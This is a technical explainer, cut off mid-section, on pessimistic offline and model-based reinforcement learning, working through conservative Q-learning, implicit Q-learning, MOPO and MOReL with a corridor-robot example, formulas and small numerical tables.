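# Pessimism in Offline and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning: Uncertainty Aversion and the Preference for Familiar States

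## Why does learning from a fixed record call for pessimism?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward. In most methods, the agent acts, observes what follows and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead learn a good way of acting from a fixed record of experience, such as the treatment histories of a hospital's patients or the logs of a robot that people drove by hand, with no further interaction during training. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, or conservative. They choose a way of acting by a deliberately low estimate of its worth, and they lower that estimate most where the record has the least data.

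In a small example, a robot stands in a corridor of four cells, with a charger in cell 4. Its *state* is the cell it occupies. Its *actions* are to step left, step right or wait, and in cell 3 it can also open a side door. The *reward* is 1 for reaching the charger, which ends the run, and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces a reward for each step it is delayed. Here it is 0.9.

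The *Q-function* puts these together. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy from then on. Under the policy "always step right", stepping right is worth 1 from cell 3, 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 1. An agent that had the Q-function of the best policy could act perfectly by taking the highest-valued action in each state, so many algorithms set out to learn it. Q-learning does this by repeating the Bellman update, which moves the estimate for a state and action towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$:

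$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The right-hand side contains another estimate, so the algorithm learns estimates from other estimates, which researchers call bootstrapping. With four cells, a table can hold the estimates. Larger problems use a neural network, which returns a number for every state and action, even those it had no data about.

### Guesses that nobody can check

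Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the record as a set of transitions, each holding a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced these transitions. An engineer can run ordinary Q-learning on such a set without collecting new steps. This often fails badly, but it sometimes works. Levine and colleagues mention a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice still improved it considerably.

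Suppose the people who drove the robot never opened the corridor's side door, which leads to a closet where the run ends with no reward. The network still returns a value for opening it, say 2. An online learner would soon correct this error. Since 2 is more than the charger's 1, the robot would open the door and get nothing, and the next update would pull the estimate towards 0. An offline learner can't try the door, so the estimate can stay at 2 throughout training. If it does, a policy that takes the highest-valued action will open the door once the robot goes into use.

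Behaviour cloning avoids all such guesses by imitating the recorded actions without using rewards. But people usually turn to offline reinforcement learning to do better than the record, which requires estimating what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The new policy then produces a different mix of states and actions from the one on which the estimates were fitted, a mismatch called *distribution shift*.

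Even a learner that only imitates correct actions can fail when it reaches states unlike those in the record. Levine and colleagues restate a result by Ross and colleagues (2011) about a learner that has the correct action for every recorded state and errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ on similar states. Over a run of $H$ steps, the best possible guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states, where the rate $\varepsilon$ no longer holds and it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. If the learner can collect correct actions for the states its own policy reaches, the guarantee improves to $H\varepsilon$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, the two bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring a constant in each.

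### Why the highest estimate is too high

Overestimates like the door's 2 are normal when an agent picks the highest of several estimates. Suppose a state offers ten actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate carries an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest is about 1.54 on average, and it falls below 0 only if all ten do, which happens about once in 1,024 draws. An agent that takes the highest estimate at face value therefore expects 1.54 on average and gets 0. The 1.54 figure comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on business decisions. With three options, the average is 0.85.

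An agent tends to overestimate the option it chooses even when the options' true values differ. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Because the agent picks the highest estimate, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is at most that of the best option. The overestimate on the chosen option is therefore at least as large as the error on the best one, which averages zero when the estimates are unbiased. The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. It shrinks as their true values move apart, because noise then seldom changes the choice. It is also smaller when the errors rise and fall together.

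Q-learning's update takes this maximum. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that the maximum can be too high even when the errors are neither independent nor random. If ten actions share one true value, and the estimates are right on average across the ten but have a mean squared error of 1, the highest estimate must exceed the true value by at least a third. In a demonstration relevant to fixed records, they fitted a separate curve for each of ten actions to exact values at a few sampled states. The maximum over the ten curves was still above the true value almost everywhere, and the errors were larger where the samples were further apart. A more flexible curve passed through every sample but had larger errors between them.

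Van Hasselt and colleagues also found the effect in Atari games, where a deep Q-network's value estimates ended well above what its policies earned, and in some games the scores fell as the overestimation set in. Their method picks the action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another, so that an upward error in the first set doesn't also inflate the evaluation. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as a partial fix for deep networks. The method relies on the two sets making different errors, but offline both learn from the same record, and neither has any data about the door.

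Bellman updates then spread the error to earlier cells. The corridor record contains many accurate steps from cell 2 to cell 3, but the update for stepping right from cell 2 uses the highest value at cell 3, which is now the door's 2 instead of the charger's 1. The estimate for that step therefore settles at 1.8, and the estimate for stepping right from cell 1 settles at 1.62. Both are twice the true value, even though the record documents both actions well. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that uniform inflation would be harmless because it would preserve the ranking of actions. In practice the errors differ between states and actions, and the updates pass on false information about which states are worth reaching.

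During this kind of training, only the actions can be unfamiliar, because every update uses a recorded state and a recorded next state. The policy encounters unfamiliar states later, when it runs. Unfamiliar actions are enough to cause problems during training. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2019), who trained a standard algorithm offline on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy's return improved at first and then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that ordinary overfitting was not the cause.

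### Learned models have the same weakness

Some algorithms first learn a model of the environment, usually a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent can then practise on *rollouts*, sequences of steps simulated with the model. Rollouts can test the agent's guesses only as accurately as the model predicts the environment. If the record contains no door openings, the model might wrongly predict a second, better charger behind the door. Every rollout through the door would then repeat the mistake, and training would favour policies that go there.

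This is *model exploitation*, and ordinary optimisation is enough to produce it. A search for the highest predicted return tends to find places where the prediction is too high, just as the highest of ten estimates tends to be too high. Rollouts can also enter unfamiliar states during training, whereas Q-learning on recorded transitions stays within the recorded states.

Levine and colleagues, following Janner and colleagues (2019), bound how far the true return can fall short of the predicted one. Suppose the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 1 per cent (in total variation distance, a measure of the gap between two distributions), the discount factor is 0.99, and the policy is identical to the behaviour policy. The bound then allows a shortfall of 198 times the largest possible reward. No policy can earn more than 100 times that reward, so the bound is uninformative. However,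 it describes the worst case, and short rollouts that branch off from recorded states limit how far errors compound. Levine and colleagues report that one model-based algorithm did reasonably well offline without modification, on tasks where naive value-based methods failed to learn anything useful.

### How far the record reaches

The *data support* is the set of state-action pairs that have positive probability under the process that produced the data. Opening the door is outside the support, or *out-of-distribution*, and the closet is an out-of-distribution state. *Coverage* is how much of what a given policy would do and encounter appears in the data, so it depends on the policy. The corridor record covers "always step right" well, but for "go to cell 3 and open the door" it lacks the crucial step of opening the door. Theorists measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient, which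 grows as the record misses more of what the target policy would visit. Steier (2025) notes in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when the coefficient is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. An offline agent cannot add coverage by exploring, as an online agent can, so it is limited to the data the behaviour policy collected.

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. Before anyone has tried the door, the odds that it opens are unknown, and that uncertainty is epistemic. If the door opened on a coin flip, a thousand recorded attempts would give a close estimate of the odds, but the next attempt would still be uncertain because of chance in the environment.

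An algorithm learning from a fixed record cannot correct an overestimate by trial, and maximisation tends to select overestimates. A pessimistic algorithm therefore judges each policy by a low estimate of its value, lowering the estimate most where epistemic uncertainty is greatest. In the simplest version, it subtracts a penalty that grows with the estimated error. If the door's value of 2 gets a penalty of 1.5 and the well-recorded step to the charger, valued at 1, gets a penalty of 0.1, the values become 0.5 and 0.9, so the robot goes to the charger. Conservative Q-learning reaches a similar result by pushing down the values of unfamiliar actions during training, and uncertainty-penalised model-based methods subtract the penalty from the rewards the model predicts. The drawback is that the robot will not find out whether the door hid something good.

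### What "staying put" could mean

The further claim that a pessimistic agent stays put, neither investigating what it doesn't know nor changing the world around it, combines four things that can occur separately even in the corridor.

Pessimism does not make doing nothing preferable in general. If the operators never let the robot idle, waiting in its cell is out-of-distribution and is penalized just as the door is.

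An algorithm can copy the recorded behaviour, taking the same actions in roughly the same proportions, or it can merely keep to actions found in the record. Levine and colleagues reproduce an example from Kumar (2019) that shows the difference. An agent must travel along a line to a goal, but the behaviour policy strongly prefers to step left, away from it. An algorithm that has to match the recorded frequencies cannot find the best route, while one that may use any action within the data support, however rare, can.

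The successful agent in that example keeps to recorded situations, which is the third meaning. At every step it may do what the operators seldom did, but it never takes an action or enters a state that is missing from the record. Most onlookers would not describe it as staying put, since it heads straight for the goal.

The last is acting to return to recorded situations. If someone carries the robot into the closet, a policy that puts a low value on unfamiliar states would tend to favor going back to the corridor, which may include pushing aside a box that blocks the way. Whether the robot can get back depends on whether the record or a learned model indicates a way out.

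## How does conservative Q-learning lower the value of unfamiliar actions?

An agent's behavior depends on which value estimates its training lowers, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers those of unfamiliar actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presented CQL as an addition of about 20 lines of code to standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

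### Two extra terms

A Q-network normally trains on the *Bellman error*, the difference between the value it returns for a recorded action and that action's *backed-up value*, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman update. Training reduces the average squared error over the record. The record has no step through the side door, so training never computes a Bellman error for the guess of 2.

CQL adds a term that pushes values down and a term that pushes them up. The downward push falls on actions drawn from a distribution $\mu$, which the designer usually sets to favour whatever the current policy would choose. The upward push falls on the recorded actions. Training then looks for the Q-function that minimises

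$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big]$$

where $D$ is the record, $y(s,a)$ is the backed-up value, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the strength of both pushes. If $\mu$ chose actions in the recorded proportions, the pushes would cancel. An action that $\mu$ picks more often than the operators did gets a net push down, and an action that it picks less often gets a net push up.

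When a table holds the values, the minimum has an exact formula. Take one state, and let $\beta(a)$ be the share of recorded visits on which the operators took action $a$. The terms that contain $Q(a)$ are

$$\alpha\,(\mu(a)-\beta(a))\,Q(a)+\tfrac12\,\beta(a)\,(Q(a)-y(a))^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives the update:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(a)=y(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

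Suppose the operators took action $a$ on 90 per cent of visits and action $b$ on 10 per cent, $\mu$ gives each action probability 0.5, $\alpha$ is 1, and the backed-up values are 10 for $a$ and 12 for $b$. The update changes the value of $a$ to 10 − (0.5/0.9 − 1), or about 10.4, and the value of $b$ to 12 − (0.5/0.1 − 1), or 8. Action $a$ now ranks above $b$ by about 2.4, although it ranked below $b$ by 2 before the update. Any $\alpha$ above 0.45 reverses the order.

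That reversal is a mistake unless 12 was an overestimate, and the formula can't show whether it was. If the state appears 10,000 times in the record, the operators tried $b$ about 1,000 times and 12 may be very accurate. If it appears ten times, the 12 is based on a single attempt. The deduction is 4 in both cases because it depends on proportions, not counts. CQL uses an action's rarity as a proxy for uncertainty and leaves the user to choose a smaller $\alpha$ when the record is large.

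For the side door, $\beta$ is zero, so the formula doesn't apply. No squared-error term counteracts the downward push on the door's value, so the value can keep falling for as long as training continues. Kumar and colleagues suggest clamping values to a fixed range if there is any doubt that they will stay bounded. The door's value only has to fall below the charger's value of 1 for the robot to ignore the door.

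### A downward push that follows the highest value

The designer still has to pick $\mu$. Evaluating each new policy in full before improving it would be expensive, so Kumar and colleagues let $\mu$ track the current values. At each step, $\mu$ is the distribution that maximises the average value plus an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability across actions. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the downward term becomes

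$$\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

This is a soft maximum, a smooth quantity slightly above the highest value. For values of 10 and 12, it is about 12.13. Kumar and colleagues call this variant CQL($\mathcal{H}$), after the usual symbol for entropy, and many later papers use it.

In the two-action state, this $\mu$ starts with 88 per cent of its weight on $b$, the action with the suspiciously high value. As $b$'s value falls, its weight shrinks and the downward push on its value weakens. The update settles at about 10.3 for $a$ and 9.6 for $b$, so the preference still flips to $a$, but by a much smaller margin. The side door's value keeps falling, but more and more slowly for the same reason.

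| | Action $a$ (90% of the record) | Action $b$ (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backed-up value | 10 | 12 |
| Downward push only, $\mu$ even | 9.4 | 7 |
| Both pushes, $\mu$ even | 10.4 | 8 |
| Both pushes, soft maximum | 10.3 | 9.6 |

### What the theorems guarantee

With the downward push alone, the deduction is $\alpha\mu/\beta$, and every action that $\mu$ can choose loses value. Theorem 3.1 of Kumar and colleagues covers this simpler objective, used to evaluate a fixed policy. It assumes that $\mu$ chooses only actions the operators sometimes took in that state. If $\alpha$ is also large enough to outweigh sampling error, then with high probability the learned value of every action in every recorded state is no higher than its true value. This is called a *pointwise* lower bound. The required $\alpha$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, and without sampling error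 any positive $\alpha$ is enough.

Theorem 3.2 covers the standard objective, with both pushes, when $\mu$ equals the policy under evaluation. It shows that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's *average* learned value in each recorded state is no higher than the true average. CQL can still overestimate individual actions. If 10 was the right value for action $a$, for example, the learned value of 10.4 is too high. But for a policy that chose evenly between the actions, the average would fall from a backed-up value of 11 to a learned value of 9.2.

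Some later papers confuse the two results. *UNIQ* (2026), which proposes adjusting pessimism state by state, attributes a bound on the value of each recorded action to CQL without distinguishing between CQL's objectives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) correctly notes that Theorem 3.2 gives no such bound.

The weaker guarantee is more useful because it comes with less underestimation. The downward push alone would have put the even policy's average at 8.2. Kumar and colleagues measured the same difference on simulated robots by subtracting each policy's actual return from its predicted return. On one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the downward push alone underestimated the return by about 157, while CQL($\mathcal{H}$) underestimated it by about 7.5. Taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble of 20 Q-networks, a common precaution, overestimated it by 885,000.

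If a policy chooses actions in exactly the recorded proportions, the penalty in Theorem 3.2 is zero and nothing offsets the sampling error, so the guarantee no longer holds. The proofs of both theorems also assume, for simplicity, that the operators took every available action at least occasionally in each recorded state, so they don't cover actions the operators never took, such as using the side door. This matters little for the bound, because the estimates for those actions fall without limit and end up below the true values.

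A larger gap is that the theorems assume a table of Q-values. Kumar and colleagues extended Theorem 3.2 to linear models and to an idealised kind of neural network, but left ordinary deep networks to future work. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, claim the first analysis of how much data CQL needs beyond the tabular case. They also found a limit that applies to any offline learner. In the environments they built, the best policy's true Q-function is known to be one of four candidates and the dataset covers that policy well. The data required can still grow with the square root of the number of states if the best action is only slightly better than the next. Their positive results therefore need a further condition, such as a clear gap between the best action and the runner-up.

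### How much a policy pays for departing from the record

Theorem 3.5 describes CQL as a charge on policies. For a table, and with $\mu$ equal to the policy $\pi$, the final policy is the one that maximises its return in an environment built from the recorded transitions, minus a charge at each state it visits. The charge is $\alpha$ times

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

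In the two-action state, the penalty is zero for copying the recorded 90–10 split, 0.11 for always taking $a$, and 9 for always taking $b$. If the operators had taken $b$ on only 1 per cent of visits, the penalty for always taking it would be 99.

The claim about staying put conflates copying the record with treating all recorded actions alike, and CQL falls between the two. It lets a policy depart from the record when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, but it penalises some recorded actions more than others. In the earlier example of an agent on a line whose behaviour policy mostly stepped away from the goal, CQL would penalise every step towards the goal, although all of those steps are in the record. Whether the agent still goes to the goal depends on $\alpha$ and the size of the reward.

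### Unfamiliar actions in familiar states

CQL's objective averages only over recorded states. Kumar and colleagues saw no need to lower values at other states because Q-learning's updates use values only at recorded states, though they acknowledge that the policy may encounter unfamiliar states once it is in use.

The penalty can also lower the values of earlier actions, because Bellman updates pass a lowered value backwards, just as they passed back the door's inflated value of 2. If the policy must take a rarely recorded action in cell 3, and the penalty lowers that action's value by 4, the value of stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 falls by 3.6 at a discount factor of 0.9. A CQL agent can therefore avoid recorded states from which it could continue only by doing something unusual. However, the updates pass lowered values back only along recorded paths.

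If someone carries the robot into the closet, the network still returns a value for each action, but neither the data nor CQL's penalty has directly shaped those values. The robot takes whichever action scores highest. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways an agent can get into such states: the policy takes an unfamiliar action, chance in the environment leads somewhere new, or something outside, such as wind or a person, disturbs the agent.

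They also give an example of this happening in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained policies on a mixture of expert and mediocre runs, then compared the states each policy visited with those in the dataset. CQL's policy reached states outside the dataset that had extremely low values, which they estimated by training a standard online algorithm until it converged. This is one dataset, in a paper that proposes a competing method, but the result is what one would expect from CQL's objective, which can keep an agent to familiar actions without keeping it in familiar states.

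CQL's penalty can influence values in states missing from the data only indirectly, through the way the network generalises. Descriptions of CQL in applied work sometimes leave this unclear. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), which uses CQL to train a system that retrieves documents for prior authorization (the approval an insurer gives before a treatment), justifies the penalty by noting that the data cover only a small fraction of the possible states. Other model-free methods, including the one in *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021), add a penalty that applies directly to unrecorded states.

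### Staying near the data without a value penalty

Earlier offline methods mostly constrained the policy and did not directly adjust the values. A *policy constraint* keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, by some measure of distance between distributions, so that updates rarely use the values of unfamiliar actions. Most such methods must first estimate the behaviour policy, which is difficult when the data come from many sources. If the behaviour policy is poor, a tight constraint also keeps the learned policy close to that poor behaviour.

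Constraining the policy does not necessarily correct the learned action values. Kumar and colleagues examined these values for BEAR, a policy-constraint method, on expert data from the Hopper task. In each recorded state, they compared the value of the recorded action with the highest value among randomly sampled actions. BEAR assigned the higher value to the random action, by a margin that grew during training, and its policy eventually got worse. With CQL, the recorded actions generally kept the higher value.

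Implicit Q-learning avoids the problem differently, by never looking up the value of an unrecorded action during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) estimates the value of a state with an *expectile*, a lopsided average of the values of the recorded actions. At a setting of 0.5 it is the ordinary mean. At 0.9, errors on actions better than the estimate count nine times as much as errors on worse ones, so the estimate moves towards the best recorded action. In the two-action state the mean is 10.2, the 0.9 expectile is 11, and the 0.99 expectile is about 11.8, close to the maximum of 12. The Q-function then trains on these state values. The method takes the expectile over actions only and averages the outcomes of each action as usual, so a lucky outcome does not make an action look good.

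Implicit Q-learning gets its policy by imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose estimated value is higher than the state's. With the 0.9 expectile and a weighting strength of 1, the probability of $b$ rises from 10 to about 45 per cent, and with a strength of 3 it rises to about 98 per cent. CQL lowered $b$ below $a$ because $b$ was rare, whereas implicit Q-learning accepts the estimate of 12 because $b$ is in the record. If 12 came from one lucky attempt, implicit Q-learning would make the mistake of preferring $b$, and CQL would not. Neither algorithm would open the side door, which implicit Q-learning never evaluates.

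Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two jobs. They train a policy only to imitate the record. When the agent runs, it samples several actions from this policy and takes the one with the highest learned value. With ten samples in the two-action state, at least one would be $b$ about 65 per cent of the time, and the agent would then choose it. They report that even an ordinary Q-function, trained without pessimism, works well for ranking the samples. The samples already lie near the record, so inflated values elsewhere rarely affect the choice.

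### How researchers use and modify CQL now

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL often earned 2 to 5 times the return of earlier offline methods. The gains were largest on data that mixed several policies. With a mixture of random and expert runs of Walker2d, a two-legged robot, CQL scored 91.1 and the best alternative scored 2.7, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. On data from a single policy, CQL usually matched the best alternative or beat it slightly. On one robotic-hand dataset, however, plain behaviour cloning scored 56.9 and the better CQL variant scored 40.3. These results don't show how CQL ranks against current methods.

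CQL is now a standard component and baseline. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) applies it to the settings that control when a phone switches between mobile cells, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) uses it as a baseline for tutoring software. *ANCHOR* (2026) builds on it for agents that learn first from recorded data and then from their own experience.

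*SeqRoute* (2026) applies CQL to a system that sends each query to a small or a large language model while keeping within a budget. When plenty of budget remains, the data contain many examples of both choices, so the penalty is mild for both. When little remains, the data rarely contain the large model, because runs that chose it tended to run out of budget, and CQL sharply lowers its value. The resulting policy saves money early on. The large model was rare in these data because it was risky, but the penalty would have been the same if operators had avoided it out of habit.

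Much of the recent work on CQL concerns the penalty strength, $\alpha$. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers often fix it between 1 and 10 or use an automatic rule that keeps the gap between familiar and unfamiliar values near a target. Lin and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on a simulated task with two cubes. The policy's actions were closest to the recorded behaviour at an $\alpha$ of 2, but it succeeded most often at 10. Settings above 10 reduced success without bringing the actions any closer to the record. Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty lowers values broadly and squeezes them together, making good and bad actions hard to tell apart. They did not test this explanation separately, and the result comes from a single task.

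*Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with one that is adjusted during training. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticise CQL for penalising all out-of-distribution actions alike. The criticism is fair for actions that nobody took, because the penalty on them depends on $\mu$ and is no smaller for an action that barely differs from a recorded one. Their alternative measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several Q-functions and lowers values most where they disagree. *UNIQ* cites a theoretical result by Bai and colleagues (2022), in which the ideal penalty on an action is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times it appears in the record. By that rule, action $b$'s penalty would be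 about 32 times smaller after 1,000 attempts than after one.

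## How do model-based methods penalise unfamiliar states?

Conservative Q-learning computes its penalty only at recorded states, so the penalty has little direct effect on other states. An algorithm that learns a model of the environment can simulate unfamiliar states and penalise the agent for entering them before it is deployed. Many current methods build on three designs. MOPO subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward, MOReL ends the simulation where the model's accuracy is uncertain, and COMBO extends conservative Q-learning to simulated states.

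### Subtracting the model's error from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace each reward in a rollout with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model is about the outcome of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the rollouts.

The agent can compute its penalised return in the model but not its true return in the environment. Yu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $u$ and $\lambda$, the penalised return is never higher than the true one. The proof uses a series of hybrid returns. Let $W_j$ be a policy's expected return if the learned model produces the outcomes of the first $j$ steps and the real environment produces the rest. Then $W_0$ is the true return $\eta$, and $W_\infty$ is the return $\hat\eta$ that the model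 predicts. Going from $W_j$ to $W_{j+1}$ changes the outcome of a single step. The effect on the return depends on

$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V(s')]$$

where $\hat P$ is the learned model, $P$ is the real environment, and $V(s')$ is the true value of continuing with the same policy from $s'$. If the model predicts that a step leads to a state worth 5, and it really leads to a state worth 3, then $G$ is 2.

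When all these changes are added up, the intermediate hybrids cancel, which gives the *telescoping lemma*:

$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,G(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the error of 2 inflates the predicted return by 1.8 if it occurs on the first step, and by about 0.63 if it occurs on the eleventh.

The average in the lemma runs over the states that the policy visits in the model, which the agent can simulate. But $G$ contains the true values $V$, which the agent doesn't know, so Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, no state is worth more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. A wrong prediction can therefore change the value by at most that amount times the total variation distance between $\hat P$ and $P$, which is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they have nothing in common.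 This gives the lower bound:

$$\eta(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Yu and colleagues use the same $\lambda$ when rewards can be negative, but it should double because the values then span twice the range.

The bound holds only if $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such an estimate *admissible*. The penalty can be large. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99 times the largest reward, so a 1 per cent error on one step incurs a penalty almost as large as that reward. If state values have a lower upper bound, $\lambda$ can be smaller. The formula gives 9 for the corridor, but no state there has a value above 1, so 0.9 is enough.

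The best policy under the penalised rewards is guaranteed a true return of at least any other policy's return minus $2\lambda$ times the estimated error along that other policy's rollouts. The error counts twice because the penalty lowers the other policy's score and the model may also underestimate its return. The model should be accurate on the steps that the operators took, so the learned policy should do at least about as well as the behaviour policy.

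MOPO should also do nearly as well as any unrecorded policy whose steps the model predicts accurately. Suppose the operators often let the robot wait in cells 1 and 3 of the corridor but never in cell 2. Waiting in cell 2 is then out-of-distribution, but a model could easily learn that waiting leaves the robot where it is. With a good error estimate, MOPO would barely penalise waiting there.

### Estimating an error that nobody can measure

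Yu and colleagues train an ensemble of neural networks that each predict a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward. They base the penalty on the largest predicted standard deviation in the ensemble. They do not claim that this estimate is admissible, which would require it to be right even where there are no data.

MOPO's predicted standard deviation reflects chance as well as epistemic uncertainty. If a door opens on a coin flip, the standard deviation stays large however often the operators have tried the door, so MOPO can penalise an action even when its odds are clear from the data.

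To train the policy, MOPO starts each rollout at a recorded state, picks a random network from the ensemble for each step, and subtracts the penalty from each reward. It then updates the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps. Rollouts in the standard benchmark tasks lasted only one or five steps.

Since the estimate comes without a guarantee, Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$. On most of the benchmark tasks they tried values of 1 and 5 and kept whichever performed better. This comparison required running the policy in the environment, which an offline learner is not supposed to do during training.

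### When the familiar route wins

Changing $\lambda$ can change which of two routes an agent chooses. Suppose route A has a predicted reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and route B has a predicted reward of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.3. After the penalty, A is worth $1-0.1\lambda$ and B is worth $2-0.3\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | B |
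| 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | B |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | A |
| 12 | −0.2 | −1.6 | A |

The agent switches to the familiar route once $\lambda$ exceeds 5, which is B's extra reward (1) divided by its extra uncertainty (0.2). If B's true reward is 2, the agent that switches gets half the reward it could have.

The last row matters if the agent can also wait, with a reward of 0 and no uncertainty. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 10, both routes have negative penalised rewards, so the agent waits. This happens only if the model's uncertainty about waiting is low. If it were 0.3, waiting would always be worth less than route A.

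### Ending the rollout where the model can't be trusted

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty, dividing all state-action pairs into *known* and *unknown*. A pair is known if the model's total variation distance from the real environment at that pair can be guaranteed to be at most a tolerance $\tau$. Every other pair is unknown, even if the model is accurate there.

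The agent then trains in a *pessimistic* copy of the environment. Known pairs behave as the model predicts. Unknown pairs lead to an extra state, HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. The value of HALT is therefore $-\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. In their theorem, Kidambi and colleagues set $\kappa$ to $R_{\max}$, the largest possible magnitude of a reward, which makes HALT as bad as the worst possible future in the real environment.

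Suppose the cut-off for the two routes is an uncertainty of 0.2, $\kappa$ is 2 and the discount factor is 0.9. HALT is worth −20, so route B is worth 2 − 18 = −16, and the agent takes route A. Raising the cut-off above 0.3 makes both routes known, and the agent takes B with no deduction.

The bound depends on how soon a policy reaches the unknown. Let $T$ be the first time that the policy takes an unknown pair in the real environment, with $T=\infty$ if it never does. If $J$ is the policy's true return and $\hat J$ is its return in the pessimistic copy, then

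$$J-\hat J\ \le\ \text{model error}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

Until time $T$, the policy has the same experience in both environments, apart from the model's small errors on known pairs. After that, the returns can differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the gap between the best and worst possible futures, and discounting multiplies this difference by $\gamma^T$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last term is $200R_{\max}$ for a policy that enters the unknown immediately, about $73R_{\max}$ for one that enters after 100 steps, and about $1.3R_{\max}$ after 500.

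In the other direction, $\hat J$ can exceed $J$ by at most the model error, so the pessimistic return is a lower bound up to an error that depends on the tolerance $\tau$. At the same discount factor, a tolerance of 1 per cent again makes the bound uninformative, while a tolerance of 0.01 per cent limits the error to about $2R_{\max}$.

With unlimited data and perfect planning, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most the last term, calculated for the best policy. The guarantee is therefore strong when the best policy stays in the known region for a long time and weak when it leaves on its first step. Kidambi and colleagues also constructed environments in which no offline algorithm can do much better, so the weakness comes from the limited data as much as from HALT.

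They trained four networks and treated a state-action pair as unknown if the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeded a threshold. They also trained the same agent in the ordinary model, without HALT. On three of the four simulated robots, its performance degraded after a few hundred rounds of improvement, as one would expect from model exploitation. With HALT, performance stayed stable, and the return in the pessimistic copy never rose far above the real return.

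### Crossing a stretch of unfamiliar ground

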